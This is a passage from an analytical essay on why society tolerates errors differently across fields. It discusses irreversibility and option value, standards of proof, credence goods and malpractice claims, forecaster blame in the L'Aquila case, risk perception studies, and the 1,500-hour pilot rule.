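- *Commit to keeping it for good.* This is worth 30 + (0.3 × 150) + (0.7 × 10) = 82.
- *Wait, and clear it later only if the plants prove useless.* This is worth 30 + (0.3 × 150) + (0.7 × 50) = 110.

A planner who compares only the two permanent choices will clear the forest. Waiting is worth 10 more than clearing, because the government can then keep the forest if the drug exists and farm the land if it doesn't.

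This advantage depends on clearing being irreversible. If the government could restore the forest at no cost, clearing now would be worth 50 + (0.3 × 150) + (0.7 × 50) = 130, which is more than waiting is worth. If restoration costs *R*, clearing now is worth 130 − 0.3*R*, so it is better than waiting until *R* reaches about 67. Reversibility is therefore a matter of degree. The OECD's *Cost‑Benefit Analysis and the Environment* gives the example of a secondary forest, which may look like the one that farmers cleared but has a different ecology.

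Waiting also has no value unless somebody learns something in the meantime. If the botanists could never find out about the drug, waiting would be worth at most 82, and the government should clear the forest at once.

Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, proved that the prospect of learning never makes immediate development more attractive when the choice is all or nothing. They illustrated the effect with a wild perennial relative of corn from the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico, using partly invented figures. The expected future benefits were $3.1 billion from developing the land and only $0.8 billion from preserving it, yet the chance to learn more was still worth $0.328 billion. A planner should therefore develop the land only if the immediate gain over preserving it exceeds $0.328 billion, whereas a planner who ignored the chance to learn would develop it for any immediate gain.

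*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that the result holds more widely than economists had recognised but fails when people are very reluctant to shift consumption from one period to another. Fisher and Hanemann also assume that learning does not depend on developing the land, since botanists can study the plants either way. In professions, learning often depends on doing the work. Surgeons find out how well a new operation works largely by performing it, so a ban on anything that might do permanent harm would also prevent much of the learning that makes caution worthwhile.

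An error does more harm when nobody can correct it later, which raises its term in the threshold formula *C*/(*C* + *L*). For a tornado warning, the permanent error is the miss, so *L* rises and forecasters should warn more readily. For a criminal court, it is usually the wrongful conviction, so *C* rises and the court should require more certainty to convict.

### Burdens of proof and Blackstone's ratio

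American courts openly treat the standard of proof as a way to divide the risk of error between the two sides. In *Santosky v. Kramer* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court described three standards. In a dispute over money, one side need only show that its case is more likely true than not, so the parties share the risk roughly equally. "Clear and convincing evidence" is an intermediate standard for cases where more than money is at stake, such as deportation or commitment to a mental hospital. In a criminal trial, the requirement of proof beyond reasonable doubt places almost all the risk on society.

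*Santosky* is the clearest case of a court raising the standard of proof because a loss was permanent. New York could end parents' rights over their children if it showed that neglect was more likely than not. The Court held that this standard was too weak, because the certainty the Constitution requires depends on what a person stands to lose and whether the loss is permanent. It wrote that few things a state does are "both so severe and so irreversible".

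But permanence isn't the only consideration. The Court acknowledged that a finding of juvenile delinquency is at least partly reversible, yet that finding requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. *In re Winship* (1970) set this rule in the case of a twelve-year-old accused of stealing $112. A boy accused of theft therefore has more protection against error than a mother who may permanently lose her child.

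Blackstone's ten-to-one ratio treats a wrongful conviction as ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal. A ratio of *n* to one sets the threshold for conviction at a probability of guilt of *n*/(*n* + 1). Pi, Parisi and Luppi (2019) note in *Quantifying Reasonable Doubt* that other English jurists preferred different ratios, which imply different thresholds.

| Ratio | Guilty people freed per innocent person convicted | Probability of guilt needed to convict |
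|---|---|---|
| Equal costs, as in a civil case | 1 | 50% |
| Matthew Hale | 5 | 83% |
| William Blackstone | 10 | 91% |
| John Fortescue | 20 | 95% |

The ratio cannot also serve as a target for the number of errors. Suppose a court tries 1,000 people and convicts anyone who is more than 91% likely to be guilty. If 900 of them are 95% likely to be guilty and the other 100 are 80% likely, the court convicts 45 innocent people and frees 80 guilty ones, a ratio of less than two to one. If those 900 people are instead 99% likely to be guilty, the court applies the same threshold but convicts only nine innocent people, and the ratio is nearly nine to one.

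Judges often quote Blackstone's ratio, but Pi and colleagues found that courts have uniformly rejected defence lawyers' requests to tell juries about it. Mock-jury experiments and surveys of judges show that people understand "beyond reasonable doubt" very differently, so the certainty required for a conviction probably varies from one jury to the next.

*The Consequences of Error in Criminal Justice* (2015) attributes the principle's rise largely to irreversible punishment, since death was the only penalty for many crimes in Blackstone's time and earlier. At the end of the eighteenth century, England had more than 200 capital offences. The article also argues that the principle has no fully persuasive justification today, because its effects on the criminal justice system as a whole may cancel out its benefits to innocent defendants, though it concedes that those effects are uncertain. The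 standard of proof has outlived the conditions in which it arose, and prosecutors must now meet it even for offences that carry a small fine.

### Extra reliability in capital cases

The death penalty should be the best test of this view, because an execution ends any chance of correcting a mistake. In 1974, North Carolina made death the automatic sentence for first-degree murder. James Woodson was sentenced under the law. By the prosecution's account, he had waited in a car as a lookout while another robber shot a shop cashier. The U.S. Supreme Court struck the law down in *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976). Justices Stewart, Powell and Stevens wrote that the finality of death makes it different in kind from imprisonment and creates a greater "need for reliability" in deciding whether it is the right punishment. A state must therefore consider the offender's character and record and the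 circumstances of the crime before it imposes a death sentence. Two other justices voted to strike down the law because they thought any death penalty was unconstitutional.

The reliability that the three justices required applies to the choice of sentence, not the finding of guilt. An innocent person misidentified by a witness may receive a careful sentencing hearing and still go to death row. The opinion gives no error rate above which a state must stop executions.

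American juries were wary of automatic death sentences long before the Court was, and often refused to convict. A North Carolina commission reported in 1949 that jurors did this because they thought some guilty defendants did not deserve to die. Their refusals are therefore better evidence that people found the penalty too harsh than that they feared making a permanent mistake.

The U.S. Supreme Court came close to stating the value of waiting in *Cruzan v. Director, Missouri Dept. of Health* (1990). Nancy Cruzan was in a persistent vegetative state, and her parents wanted doctors to stop feeding her through a tube. The Court allowed Missouri to require clear and convincing evidence that she would have wanted this. It reasoned that if the state wrongly kept her alive, medical advances or new evidence of her wishes might still lead to a correction, whereas a wrong decision to stop was "not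 susceptible of correction".

Justice Brennan's dissent disputed both halves of this argument. He wrote that an error in either direction is irrevocable for the patient, because nobody can later undo years of unwanted treatment. He also thought that new evidence was unlikely to emerge, and that no cure was in prospect because so much of her brain had deteriorated. This second objection matches the economic model, in which waiting has no value when there is nothing to learn.

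### Where society accepts permanent harm

Despite these rules, society accepts a great deal of permanent harm. Nearly one in six surgical inpatients has a major adverse event, which can include death, and no regulator in the US or England caps the rate. At least 4.1% of people sentenced to death in the US between 1973 and 2004 were probably innocent, even though most of that period came after *Woodson*.

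Private flying is the clearest counterexample. The same agency sets the safety targets for small private aircraft and airliners, but its target for private flying allows about 360 times as many deaths per hour for each person on board. Death is equally irreversible in both, so irreversibility cannot explain any of the gap.

Defenders of the view can reply that surgeons treat people who are already ill, so not operating may be worse. Suppose a disease kills 20 in every 100 patients without an operation, and the operation cures it but kills three. Refusing to operate would prevent three permanent errors but allow 20 deaths that are just as permanent. Waiting doesn't keep the patient's options open either if the disease is getting worse. This is consistent with the economic theory. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, concluded that a firm should commit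 to a permanent investment when delay would cost more than the information it would bring. The OECD describes a similar conflict over climate change, where governments cannot recover money spent on cutting emissions but may not be able to reverse the warming either.

The reply works for the unavoidable risks of a necessary operation, but not for harm that better care would have prevented. For every 100 surgical patients, about 12 adverse events were definitely or probably preventable.

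Consent is another possible defence. A competent adult can refuse treatment, so a patient who agrees to an operation has accepted its known risks. Private pilots choose to fly, which fits Starr's finding that people accept much greater risks in voluntary activities. But consent is weaker when people don't know the risks. Few patients are likely to know how often hospitals harm people, and a passenger in a friend's aircraft may not know how much more dangerous it is than an airliner.

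Neither defence applies to the death penalty. The defendant has not consented and gains nothing from the sentence, and the state could choose life imprisonment, which leaves time to find a mistake. However, the 4.1% refers to death sentences, not executions. Many of the innocent people were probably resentenced to life, so the share of executed prisoners who were innocent may well be lower. Lawyers and courts also search hardest for mistakes while a prisoner faces execution, as the view would predict.

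That extra scrutiny decreases once a prisoner moves to a life sentence. A life sentence can be reversed in principle, but in practice somebody has to keep looking for the error.

Defenders who reply this way give up the claim that permanence alone sets the limit. They must ask what an activity offers the person at risk and whether that person agreed to it before giving weight to irreversibility. Their narrower view is that when two activities offer similar benefits and people have consented to them to a similar degree, society should be stricter with the one whose errors cannot be undone.

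## The view that errors are tolerated when no one can be blamed

Permanent harm often goes unpunished because nobody can show whose fault it was. A patient who dies of an infection after an operation may have had a careless surgeon or may have been unlucky, and the family usually can't tell which. On this view, society tolerates errors to the extent that they are hard to tell apart from bad luck.

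Before anyone is punished for an error, somebody must notice it, trace it to a person or firm, and prove that it caused the harm. If each step succeeds half the time, independently of the others, only one error in eight leads to a sanction. A profession in that position could make eight times as many errors as one whose errors always lead to a sanction, and still face the same number of lawsuits and demands for new rules, without anyone deciding to be lenient.

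### Services whose quality the buyer never learns

Credence goods are goods and services whose quality is expensive to judge even after the purchase, so their failures can go unnoticed. Darby and Karni (1973) introduced the category in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*. It extended Phillip Nelson's 1970 distinction between search goods such as clothes, which buyers can inspect before they pay, and experience goods such as wine, which they can judge only afterwards. *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts* gives everyday examples. New brake shoes work just as well if there was nothing wrong with the old ones, so the driver can't tell whether the replacement was needed. A wisdom tooth may start to hurt even though it was in perfect condition at the last check-up, so a toothache doesn't prove that the dentist missed something.

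The seller of a credence good can do too little, do too much, or charge for work not done. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) shows how the buyer's information determines which of these happens. Suppose a customer pays a garage only if the car runs afterwards. The mechanic won't be paid for too small a repair, but can make a minor one and charge for a major one. If the customer asks to see the old parts, the mechanic can no longer charge for parts that weren't replaced, but can still replace parts that were fine.

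Customers can therefore detect too little work much more easily than too much, so an expert who fears blame has a reason to do too much. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely than doctors and their families to have one of seven major operations. This is what one would expect if patients who understand medicine refuse unnecessary operations, though the difference could also arise because doctors are healthier than other people.

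### Negligent injuries and malpractice claims

If hospital care is a credence good, many patients harmed by negligence will never complain. Localio and colleagues tested this by matching the Harvard study's medical records with malpractice claims. The reviewers had judged that negligence injured 280 of the patients, only eight of whom had filed a claim. After weighting to represent the whole state, the share who filed was 1.53% (95% confidence interval 0 to 3.2%).

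The statewide totals overstate how often victims of negligence sued. New York had 3,570 malpractice claims, or one for every 7.6 negligent injuries, but most of the claims in the sample came from patients whom the reviewers did not think negligence had injured. The Doctors Company's *Harvard Study Continues to Distort Healthcare Quality Debate* reports that the reviewers found no medical injury in 26 of the 51 matched claims, and evidence that malpractice caused an injury in only nine. The company insures doctors against malpractice claims and has an interest in showing that they are unfounded, but its figures are consistent with Localio and colleagues' conclusion that litigation rarely holds anyone accountable for substandard care.

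These results show that most negligence goes unpunished, but not why. Some patients may not have known that anyone had made a mistake. Others may have recovered quickly, or had losses too small to interest a lawyer. The many claims without negligence also complicate the view, because they suggest that patients sue when they suspect somebody is at fault, whether or not they are right.

Leape and colleagues attributed 75% of injuries from diagnostic mishaps to negligence, compared with 17% of those from surgery. When a doctor misses a cancer, the patient gets sicker from a disease they already had, so the harm looks like the normal course of the illness. Negligence was therefore more common where patients would find it harder to notice. But reviewers who know how a case ended may be too quick to call a missed diagnosis negligent.

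Never events are the opposite case, because the cause is clear from the event itself. A swab left inside a patient's abdomen can only have come from an operating team. Under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur*, English and American courts may infer negligence from such an event without direct evidence of what went wrong. NHS England publishes counts of never events by type, but no equivalent for ordinary complications such as bleeding, which are far more common.

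### Why one forecast cannot be proved wrong

Forecasters can be even harder to blame than doctors. If a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, neither a wet day nor a dry one proves the forecast wrong, because a single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%.

Many forecasts together can show that a forecaster is unreliable. Forecasters are calibrated if the events to which they give a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. If a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on each of 200 days, it should rain on about 60 of them, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.3 × 0.7), or about 6.5. If it rains on 85, the result is nearly four standard deviations too high, and the forecaster has almost certainly been understating the chance of rain. But calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts 30% every day is perfectly calibrated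 but doesn't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be wet.

This test needs a long record, which forecasters of rare disasters seldom have. The seismologist Francesco Mulargia estimates that 99 out of 100 earthquake swarms, or clusters of small tremors, do not lead to a major earthquake (Cartlidge 2015, *Why Italian earthquake scientists were exonerated*). Suppose one expert puts the chance at 1% and another at 2%. A hundred swarms would produce about one major earthquake if the first expert is right and two if the second is, which is too small a difference to show who is right. Telling them apart with much confidence would take roughly a thousand swarms, which would produce about ten major earthquakes in one case and twenty in the other.

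Tornado warnings don't fit this view well. Each one proves right or wrong within the hour, everyone knows who issued it, and the weather service publishes the results. Yet Americans tolerate a false alarm rate of about 70%, so the difficulty of assigning blame can't be the reason.

### The L'Aquila trial

Italian prosecutors tried to hold earthquake experts criminally responsible after the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, a city in central Italy. Small earthquakes had been shaking the area for months, and a local technician was predicting a big one. On 31 March, the day after a magnitude 4 tremor, the Major Risks Commission, an expert panel that advises the government, met in the city to assess the danger. Columbia Law School's *Italian Scientists' Convictions for Not Predicting Earthquake Reversed* (2014) reports that the scientists thought a large earthquake was possible but unlikely.

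The public heard a more definite message from Bernardo De Bernardinis, deputy head of the Civil Protection Department, in a television interview recorded before the meeting and aired afterwards. He said that scientists had told him there was "no danger" because the tremors were releasing energy, an idea that most seismologists reject. A magnitude 6.3 earthquake struck at 3:32 a.m. on 6 April and killed 309 people.

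Prosecutors charged De Bernardinis and six scientists with manslaughter. They alleged that the seven had assessed the risk carelessly and given residents vague and falsely reassuring information, which led 29 people to stay indoors who would otherwise have gone outside. In October 2012, after a 13-month trial, Judge Marco Billi convicted all seven and sentenced each to six years in prison, two more than the prosecutor had requested. He also barred them from public service for life and ordered them to pay €7.8 million in compensation.

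Many scientists thought that the judge, Billi, had punished their colleagues for failing to predict an earthquake. Billi denied this in his written reasons, saying that the task of the accused "was certainly not to predict the earthquake" (quoted in UPI, 2013). Scotti explains in *The Sentence in the L'Aquila Earthquake Trial* that Billi considered the reassurance to be the error. If nobody can predict earthquakes, nobody can rule one out.

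Billi also had to link the reassurance to particular deaths. Relatives testified about how each victim had reacted to earlier tremors, whether they knew what the commission had concluded, and what they did afterwards. He excluded some deaths, including that of an elderly woman who usually slept near her front door after a tremor, because her roof collapsed too quickly for this to have saved her. The defence argued that relatives' memories were unreliable and that the minutes of the meeting had not been public before the earthquake.

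The appeal court acquitted the six scientists in November 2014 and reduced De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, suspended. Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk* reports that it cleared him over 16 of the deaths and upheld his conviction for the other 13. According to Cartlidge, the three appeal judges agreed that official reassurance had kept some victims indoors, but blamed only De Bernardinis for it. They thought Billi should have judged the scientists by the science of the time instead of by loosely worded legal duties. They also found no reason to think the swarm had raised the risk of a major earthquake, a conclusion Mulargia called "scientifically false". Italy's highest court upheld both results in November 2015, according to Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case* (2015).

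The final outcome fits the view closely. The earthquake refuted De Bernardinis's statement that there was no danger, and witnesses could name people who had believed him. The scientists had called a major earthquake unlikely, which a single earthquake could not disprove. But the first verdict shows that a court may convict experts for a hedged assessment when hundreds of people have died. Governments can also punish forecasters without proving anything, as Hungary's did in 2022 by dismissing two senior forecasters over a predicted storm that missed Budapest.

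Punishing only missed disasters also gives experts a reason to warn too often. If a missed disaster is nine times as bad for the public as a needless warning, forecasters should warn once the probability reaches 10%. But if the risk of prison makes a miss 99 times as bad for the forecaster as a needless warning, the forecaster has reason to warn at 1%. After the convictions, a lawyer for one of the scientists predicted that experts would warn too often and lose credibility.

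### Blame for the nearest person

People sometimes blame the wrong person, especially when machines are involved. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the operator takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the system and the people who designed and managed it.

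Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of cooling water, and the reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve then jammed open and drained water from around the core. Backup cooling water couldn't get through because workers had left valves closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed that they were closed. The operators had no direct gauge of the water level around the core. They inferred it from a separate tank that stayed full, concluded that there was too much water, and shut off the emergency pumps.

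Elish acknowledges that the operators made the accident worse. But the designers had given them misleading instruments, and the managers had ignored repeated problems with clogging and cut corners on valve tests. Early news reports nevertheless focused on human error. A presidential commission concluded that "except for human failures" the accident would have been minor, although it also criticised the plant's management and design.

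Elish thinks the same may happen with self-driving cars. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. Prosecutors later declined to charge Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

How easily people can trace an error therefore depends partly on who was closest to it. An organisation that can pass the blame to an operator may go on failing at a rate society would not accept if it blamed the organisation. The operator is punished but cannot redesign the system.

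### How provable fault is in different occupations

Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*, studies whether professionals who use AI can demonstrate their own skill by accepting liability for mistakes. He quantifies how easily clients can prove fault as *θ*, the probability that someone can attribute a failure and prove it. A professional who pays the client's exact loss, but only for proven failures, bears on average a share *θ* of the harm. To bear all of it, the professional would have to pay 1/*θ* times the loss for each proven failure.

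| Occupation | Assumed chance of proving a failure (*θ*) | Bauer's reason | Payment needed per £100 of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | 0.85 | Regulations require detailed working papers | £118 |
| Software development | 0.80 | Version histories and tests show who introduced a fault | £125 |
| Radiology | 0.70 | Hospitals keep the images | £143 |
| Legal research | 0.50 | Clients can check citations, but struggle to prove that advice caused a loss | £200 |
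| Social work | 0.25 | Several agencies share responsibility, and causes are hard to establish | £400 |

American courts generally refuse to enforce agreed damages that are out of proportion to the loss, so a client there can't make up for the difficulty of proof by negotiating a larger payment. Bauer's alternative is to raise *θ*, for instance by keeping better records.

The values in the table are assumptions that Bauer based on published evidence and his own reasoning. He did not measure how often anyone proves fault. Only one of the ranked occupations, legal research, belongs to the five professions compared here. The ranking is plausible but a poor guide to who gets punished. Social work comes last, yet the London borough of Haringey dismissed its head of children's services in 2008 after the death of Peter Connelly, a toddler whom its staff had been monitoring. The Court of Appeal later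 found that she had been treated unfairly.

### Whether blame reduces errors

Making errors easier to attribute may increase punishment without making errors less common. Never events are among the easiest medical errors to trace, and English hospitals still report hundreds of them a year.

Defenders can answer that the view is about how much failure society tolerates, not how much occurs. The official limit for never events is zero, while ordinary complications have no limit, as the view predicts. Also, no one knows how many objects surgeons would leave inside patients if nobody traced them.

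They can also answer that tracing an error doesn't help much unless somebody is penalized for it, and a never event seldom costs the hospital much. Bauer simplifies NHS liability to a shared pool in which a hospital's own record doesn't affect what it pays. He also cites a laboratory experiment by Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Matthias Sutter (2011), which found that making sellers liable for poor service disciplined them, while letting buyers verify which service they had received did not. This answer is convincing, but it weakens the view, because if society can easily trace an error and still penalizes it only mildly, something other than attributability must explain the leniency.

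Harsh penalties may also lead people to hide errors. Hospitals report never events themselves, so a heavier penalty could reduce reports without making patients safer. After the L'Aquila appeal, the seismologist Ian Main told Scientific American that the threat of prosecution would discourage honest opinions.

Aviation reduces this problem by investigating the causes of accidents separately from who is to blame. Under international rules, accident investigators aim to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame. American pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty. Airlines have achieved their very low accident rate under these rules, which suggests that finding the cause of an error improves safety more than identifying who made it.

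Private flying is again hard to explain on this view. Federal investigators look into fatal crashes of small aircraft as well as airliners, and can often trace them to the pilot, yet the FAA tolerates a far higher death rate in private flying than in airline flying. Part of the gap may arise because people can still sue and regulate an airline after a crash, whereas a private pilot at fault often dies in it. But the FAA could still tighten the rules for every other private pilot.

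## The view that visible and dreaded failures are tolerated least

A third view is that society is strictest about the failures it sees and fears. This may explain why the FAA tolerates so many more deaths in private flying than on airlines, a difference that neither irreversibility nor blame could explain. A fatal private crash kills fewer than two people on average, while an airliner crash can kill hundreds and make news around the world.

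The strongest form of this view holds that one crash that kills 200 people leads to new rules, while the deaths of 200 patients in 200 separate hospitals lead to no change. *On error management* (Helmreich, 2000) compares how aviation and medicine respond to failure. Airline accidents are rare and conspicuous and often kill many people, so investigators study each one exhaustively and publish their findings, and remedies follow. Medical injuries happen to one patient at a time and seldom make national news. When the paper was published, medicine had no standard way to investigate them or spread the lessons.

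Helmreich cited a US Institute of Medicine estimate that medical errors kill between 44,000 and 98,000 Americans a year. That equals four to nine plane crashes a week that each kill 200 people, and no airline industry would survive a month of such crashes. However, the comparison mainly explains why aviation learns more from its failures. A hospital that investigates its errors badly may keep harming patients because it doesn't know how to stop, even if the public would not accept the harm.

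### Dread and unknown risk

The 1978 study by Fischhoff and colleagues, which introduced expressed preference, also tried to measure what makes a risk frightening. In it, 76 members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands rated 30 activities and technologies, including skiing, surgery and nuclear power, on nine seven-point scales. The scales included whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether it kills one person at a time or many at once, and whether people can think about it calmly.

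Many of the ratings overlapped. For example, people who call a risk voluntary usually also call it controllable and familiar. Factor analysis, a statistical method that replaces overlapping ratings with a few underlying scores, reduced the nine scales to two factors:

- *Dread risk* is high for hazards that seem likely to kill many people at once, are almost certainly fatal when something goes wrong, and frighten people at a gut level.
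- *Unknown risk* is high for hazards that are new, involuntary, slow to take effect, and poorly understood by scientists and by the people exposed to them.

Dread mattered more for regulation. Slovic and colleagues reviewed such studies and reported that the higher a hazard scored on dread, the more laypeople wanted strict rules to reduce its risk. Experts' judgements of risk followed expected annual deaths much more closely.

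Some analysts had tried to model the public's reaction with a formula in which the social cost of an accident that kills *N* people is *N*<sup>α</sup>, with α greater than 1. If α is 1.2, a crash with 200 deaths counts as 200<sup>1.2</sup>, or about 577, while 200 deaths in separate accidents count as 200. Slovic and colleagues thought no such formula could work, because the accident at Three Mile Island caused no immediate deaths but led to stricter regulation of nuclear power. They proposed that people react to an accident's signal value, which is what people infer from it about future accidents.

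To test this, they asked 21 women to rate ten invented accidents. Some were of a familiar kind, such as a bus skidding on ice. Others suggested a wider problem, such as a crash caused by badly designed steering in a new model of car. The number of deaths affected how much suffering the women thought an accident caused, but it was unrelated to how worried they would be or how much effort they thought should go into preventing a repeat. Those ratings depended on how informative the accident was. In a second study, 78 students rated accidents that killed one or two people in each of 30 activities, and their ratings of signal value and seriousness had a correlation of 0.94. The correlation may be this high partly because the students took the two questions to be much the same.

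A plane crash can alarm people more than 200 hospital deaths because of its signal value, or what it suggests about future risk. Other aircraft may have the same fault, whereas a patient's death seems to reveal little about the risk of anyone else's operation. That impression is often wrong, since a hospital with poor infection control endangers every patient.

### What people said they would accept

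Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the 1978 study online in August 2013. They recruited 83 Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, and excluded eight who had clearly not read the instructions. Of the 75 who remained, 33 first rated the risk of dying from each activity and 42 first rated its benefits. Everyone then said whether the present risk was acceptable, too high, or lower than it needed to be, and by what multiple it should change.

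The researchers turned each answer into an adjustment factor. Somebody who wants an activity to be three times safer gives it a factor of 3, and somebody who would accept twice the risk gives it a factor of ½. A factor above 1 means the person thinks the activity is too dangerous.

| Activity | Factor, people who rated risks | Factor, people who rated benefits | Dread (1 to 7) | Kills one at a time (1) or many at once (7) |
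|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial aviation | 0.7 | 0.8 | 4.49 | 6.00 |
| Private flying | 2.5 | 2.2 | 4.19 | 5.40 |
| Surgery | 3.4 | 2.6 | 4.58 | 2.28 |
| Motor vehicles | 7.9 | 4.7 | 2.56 | 4.10 |

These results contradict the view. Respondents would have let airlines be 25% to 40% riskier, even though an airliner had crashed at San Francisco a month earlier, but they wanted surgery to be about three times safer. They dreaded the two about equally and thought flights far more likely to kill many people at once, so if the view were right, they would have been stricter with airlines than with surgery. They wanted the largest safety improvement for cars, which they dreaded least of the four.

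Respondents accepted more total risk from airlines than from surgery, not just a larger increase. Their acceptable risk, estimated by dividing perceived risk by the adjustment factor, was 46 and 42 for airlines in the two groups, and 13 and 17 for surgery. This partly answers the objection that airlines may have scored below 1 only because public dread had already made them so safe. But the scale measures perceived risk, so nobody can convert these figures into death rates.

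Across all 30 activities, dread helped predict how risky people thought an activity was, but not how much risk they would accept. In 1978, people tended to want larger risk reductions for activities they thought riskier, with correlations of 0.66 and 0.75 in the two groups. In 2013, the correlations were only 0.19 and 0.25. Respondents rated handguns the riskiest item but wanted almost no change in their risk.

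The sample was small, so a few extreme answers can move the averages. If one person in a group of 33 changes an answer from 1 to 1,000, the group's geometric mean rises by 23%, even though the researchers used that mean to limit the effect of extreme answers. That may be why respondents appeared to want skiing to be between seven and twelve times safer. Still, both groups put airlines below 1 and the other three activities in the table well above it.

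### The social amplification of risk

Survey respondents consider 30 risks in one sitting, while legislators often write rules soon after a disaster. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) tried to explain how a small event can produce a very large reaction. They compared news of an accident to a signal that passes through a series of "stations", such as scientists, journalists, government agencies, campaign groups and friends. Each station passes on part of the information and adds an interpretation. The reaction tends to grow when coverage is heavy or dramatic, when experts disagree in public, and when the subject has strong associations, as nuclear power has with mushroom clouds.

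The reaction has further effects, which spread from the victims to the company, its industry and sometimes unrelated industries. When Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese, worldwide consumption of the cheese fell by more than 25%, including that of cheese from French rivals who had at first welcomed the news. Other effects include stricter regulation, higher insurance costs and new qualifications for staff. Some of these effects can increase the danger. After Three Mile Island, operators around the world shut down and restarted reactors more often for safety checks, although shutdown and restart are the riskiest stages of operation.

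The same process can also weaken a signal. Kasperson and colleagues gave the examples of smoking, driving without a seat belt and radon gas in homes, which kill many people without causing much alarm. Most surgical harm probably belongs in this group. An airliner crash involves investigators, reporters, bereaved families and politicians, while a fatal infection after surgery may be known only to the ward staff and the family.

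The framework is useful as a description but hard to test. Any strong reaction counts as amplification and any weak one as attenuation, so no outcome could contradict it. It was proposed as a starting point for a theory, leaving open whether a full theory could predict reactions. It also rejects the idea that experts know the "true" risk and the public distorts it, so a large reaction to a crash is not necessarily an overreaction.

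### Colgan Air 3407 and the 1,500-hour rule

On 12 February 2009, a Colgan Air turboprop stalled and crashed as it approached Buffalo, New York, killing all 49 people on board and one on the ground. According to The Air Current, an aviation news service, the captain repeatedly pulled back on the controls when he should have pushed forward. Both pilots were short of sleep. Minutes before the crash, when they should have been talking only about the flight, the first officer mentioned how little experience she had with icy weather. The captain replied that Colgan had hired him with about 625 flying hours.

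The transcript of that conversation became public, as did the first officer's first-year pay of less than $16,000. People were angry mainly at an industry that cut corners and a regulator that let it. A regional jet crash in Kentucky in 2006 had killed about as many people without leading to a comparable law. This fits the idea of signal value, since the public took the Colgan crash as a sign that other regional airlines were probably no better.

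The victims' families lobbied Congress, and in August 2010 it passed a law that changed the rules on pilots' fatigue, training and records. The law also required first officers to have an airline transport pilot certificate, which normally takes 1,500 hours of flying. Previously, they could start with as few as 190 hours. The National Transportation Safety Board had investigated the crash and made 25 new recommendations, none of which concerned flying hours.

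The hours requirement would not have kept either pilot out of the cockpit that night. The captain had 3,379 hours and the first officer 2,244, according to Boss, Depperschmidt and colleagues in *Characteristics of Pilots Involved in U.S. Air Carrier Accidents*. The strongest argument for the rule is that it would have delayed the captain's hiring, and perhaps the first officer's. The Flight Safety Foundation reported that an FAA notice put the first officer below 1,500 hours when she joined Colgan, though she told the captain she had had 1,600.

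Experts doubted the requirement from the start. The foundation's president, William Voss, said in 2010 that he understood its aim but was not sure it would work (Werfelman, 2010, *Counting the Hours*). When the FAA issued the rule three years later, it said it had found "no quantifiable relationship" between the 1,500 hours and accidents, but Congress had left it no choice. The FAA's *Pilot Certification and Qualification Requirements for Air Carrier Operations* (2013) put the cost of requiring the certificate at $6.4 billion and listed "No Identifiable Accident Benefits". The agency saved $2.3 billion of that cost by giving credit for military flying and aviation degrees. It also added training that it expected to cost $313 million and produce $577 million in safety benefits.

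The main evidence that the 1,500-hour rule works is the airline safety record since. In *How the 1,500-Hour Rule Transformed Airline Safety*, Perkinson (2026) counts nearly 1,100 deaths in US airline accidents in the 20 years before the change and says the fatality rate fell by 99.8% between 2010 and 2024. He writes for the pilots' union, whose members gain from a shortage of qualified pilots. The fall is real, but the same law brought in the other reforms, and the hours requirement did not apply until August 2013.

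Studies of pilots do not settle the matter either. Boss and colleagues examined 50 major US airline accidents from 1991 to 2010 and found that 96% of the first officers had at least 2,000 hours. The other two had fewer than 1,500, but investigators did not cite pilot performance in either accident. It is hard to judge risk from these figures without knowing how many hours most first officers had. If 96% of all first officers had at least 2,000 hours, those with fewer had accidents at the same rate as the rest. The Pilot Source Study of 2018 found that, among nearly 10,000 pilots at regional airlines, those with 1,500 hours or fewer tended to do better in initial training. Those pilots had mostly come through the armed forces or aviation degrees, so better preparation may explain their results, and doing well in training is not the same as avoiding crashes.

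The rule may have improved safety by making pilots harder to replace, a benefit its supporters did not emphasise. The Air Current suggests that such pilots may be more willing to refuse an unsafe flight. The Colgan first officer was ill on the night of the crash, but would have had to pay for a hotel if she had called in sick. Starting pay for first officers at regional airlines was about $21 an hour in 2009, and two such airlines raised it to $90 in 2022, when pilots were scarce. Nobody has measured whether scarcity makes pilots more willing to refuse, and higher pay also leaves airlines less money for maintenance and newer aircraft.

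### The dismissal of Hungary's weather chiefs

A failure can be highly visible without hurting anyone. Telex's *Hungary's top weather experts fired after wrong forecast on national holiday* (2022) describes a case from 2022, when Hungary's government planned to celebrate the 20 August national holiday with what it advertised as Europe's biggest firework display. The National Meteorological Service put the chance of a storm in Budapest that evening at 75% to 80%, and the government postponed the display by a week, seven hours before it was due to start. The evening stayed dry. Two days later, the government dismissed the head of the service, Kornélia Radics, and her deputy, Gyula Horváth.

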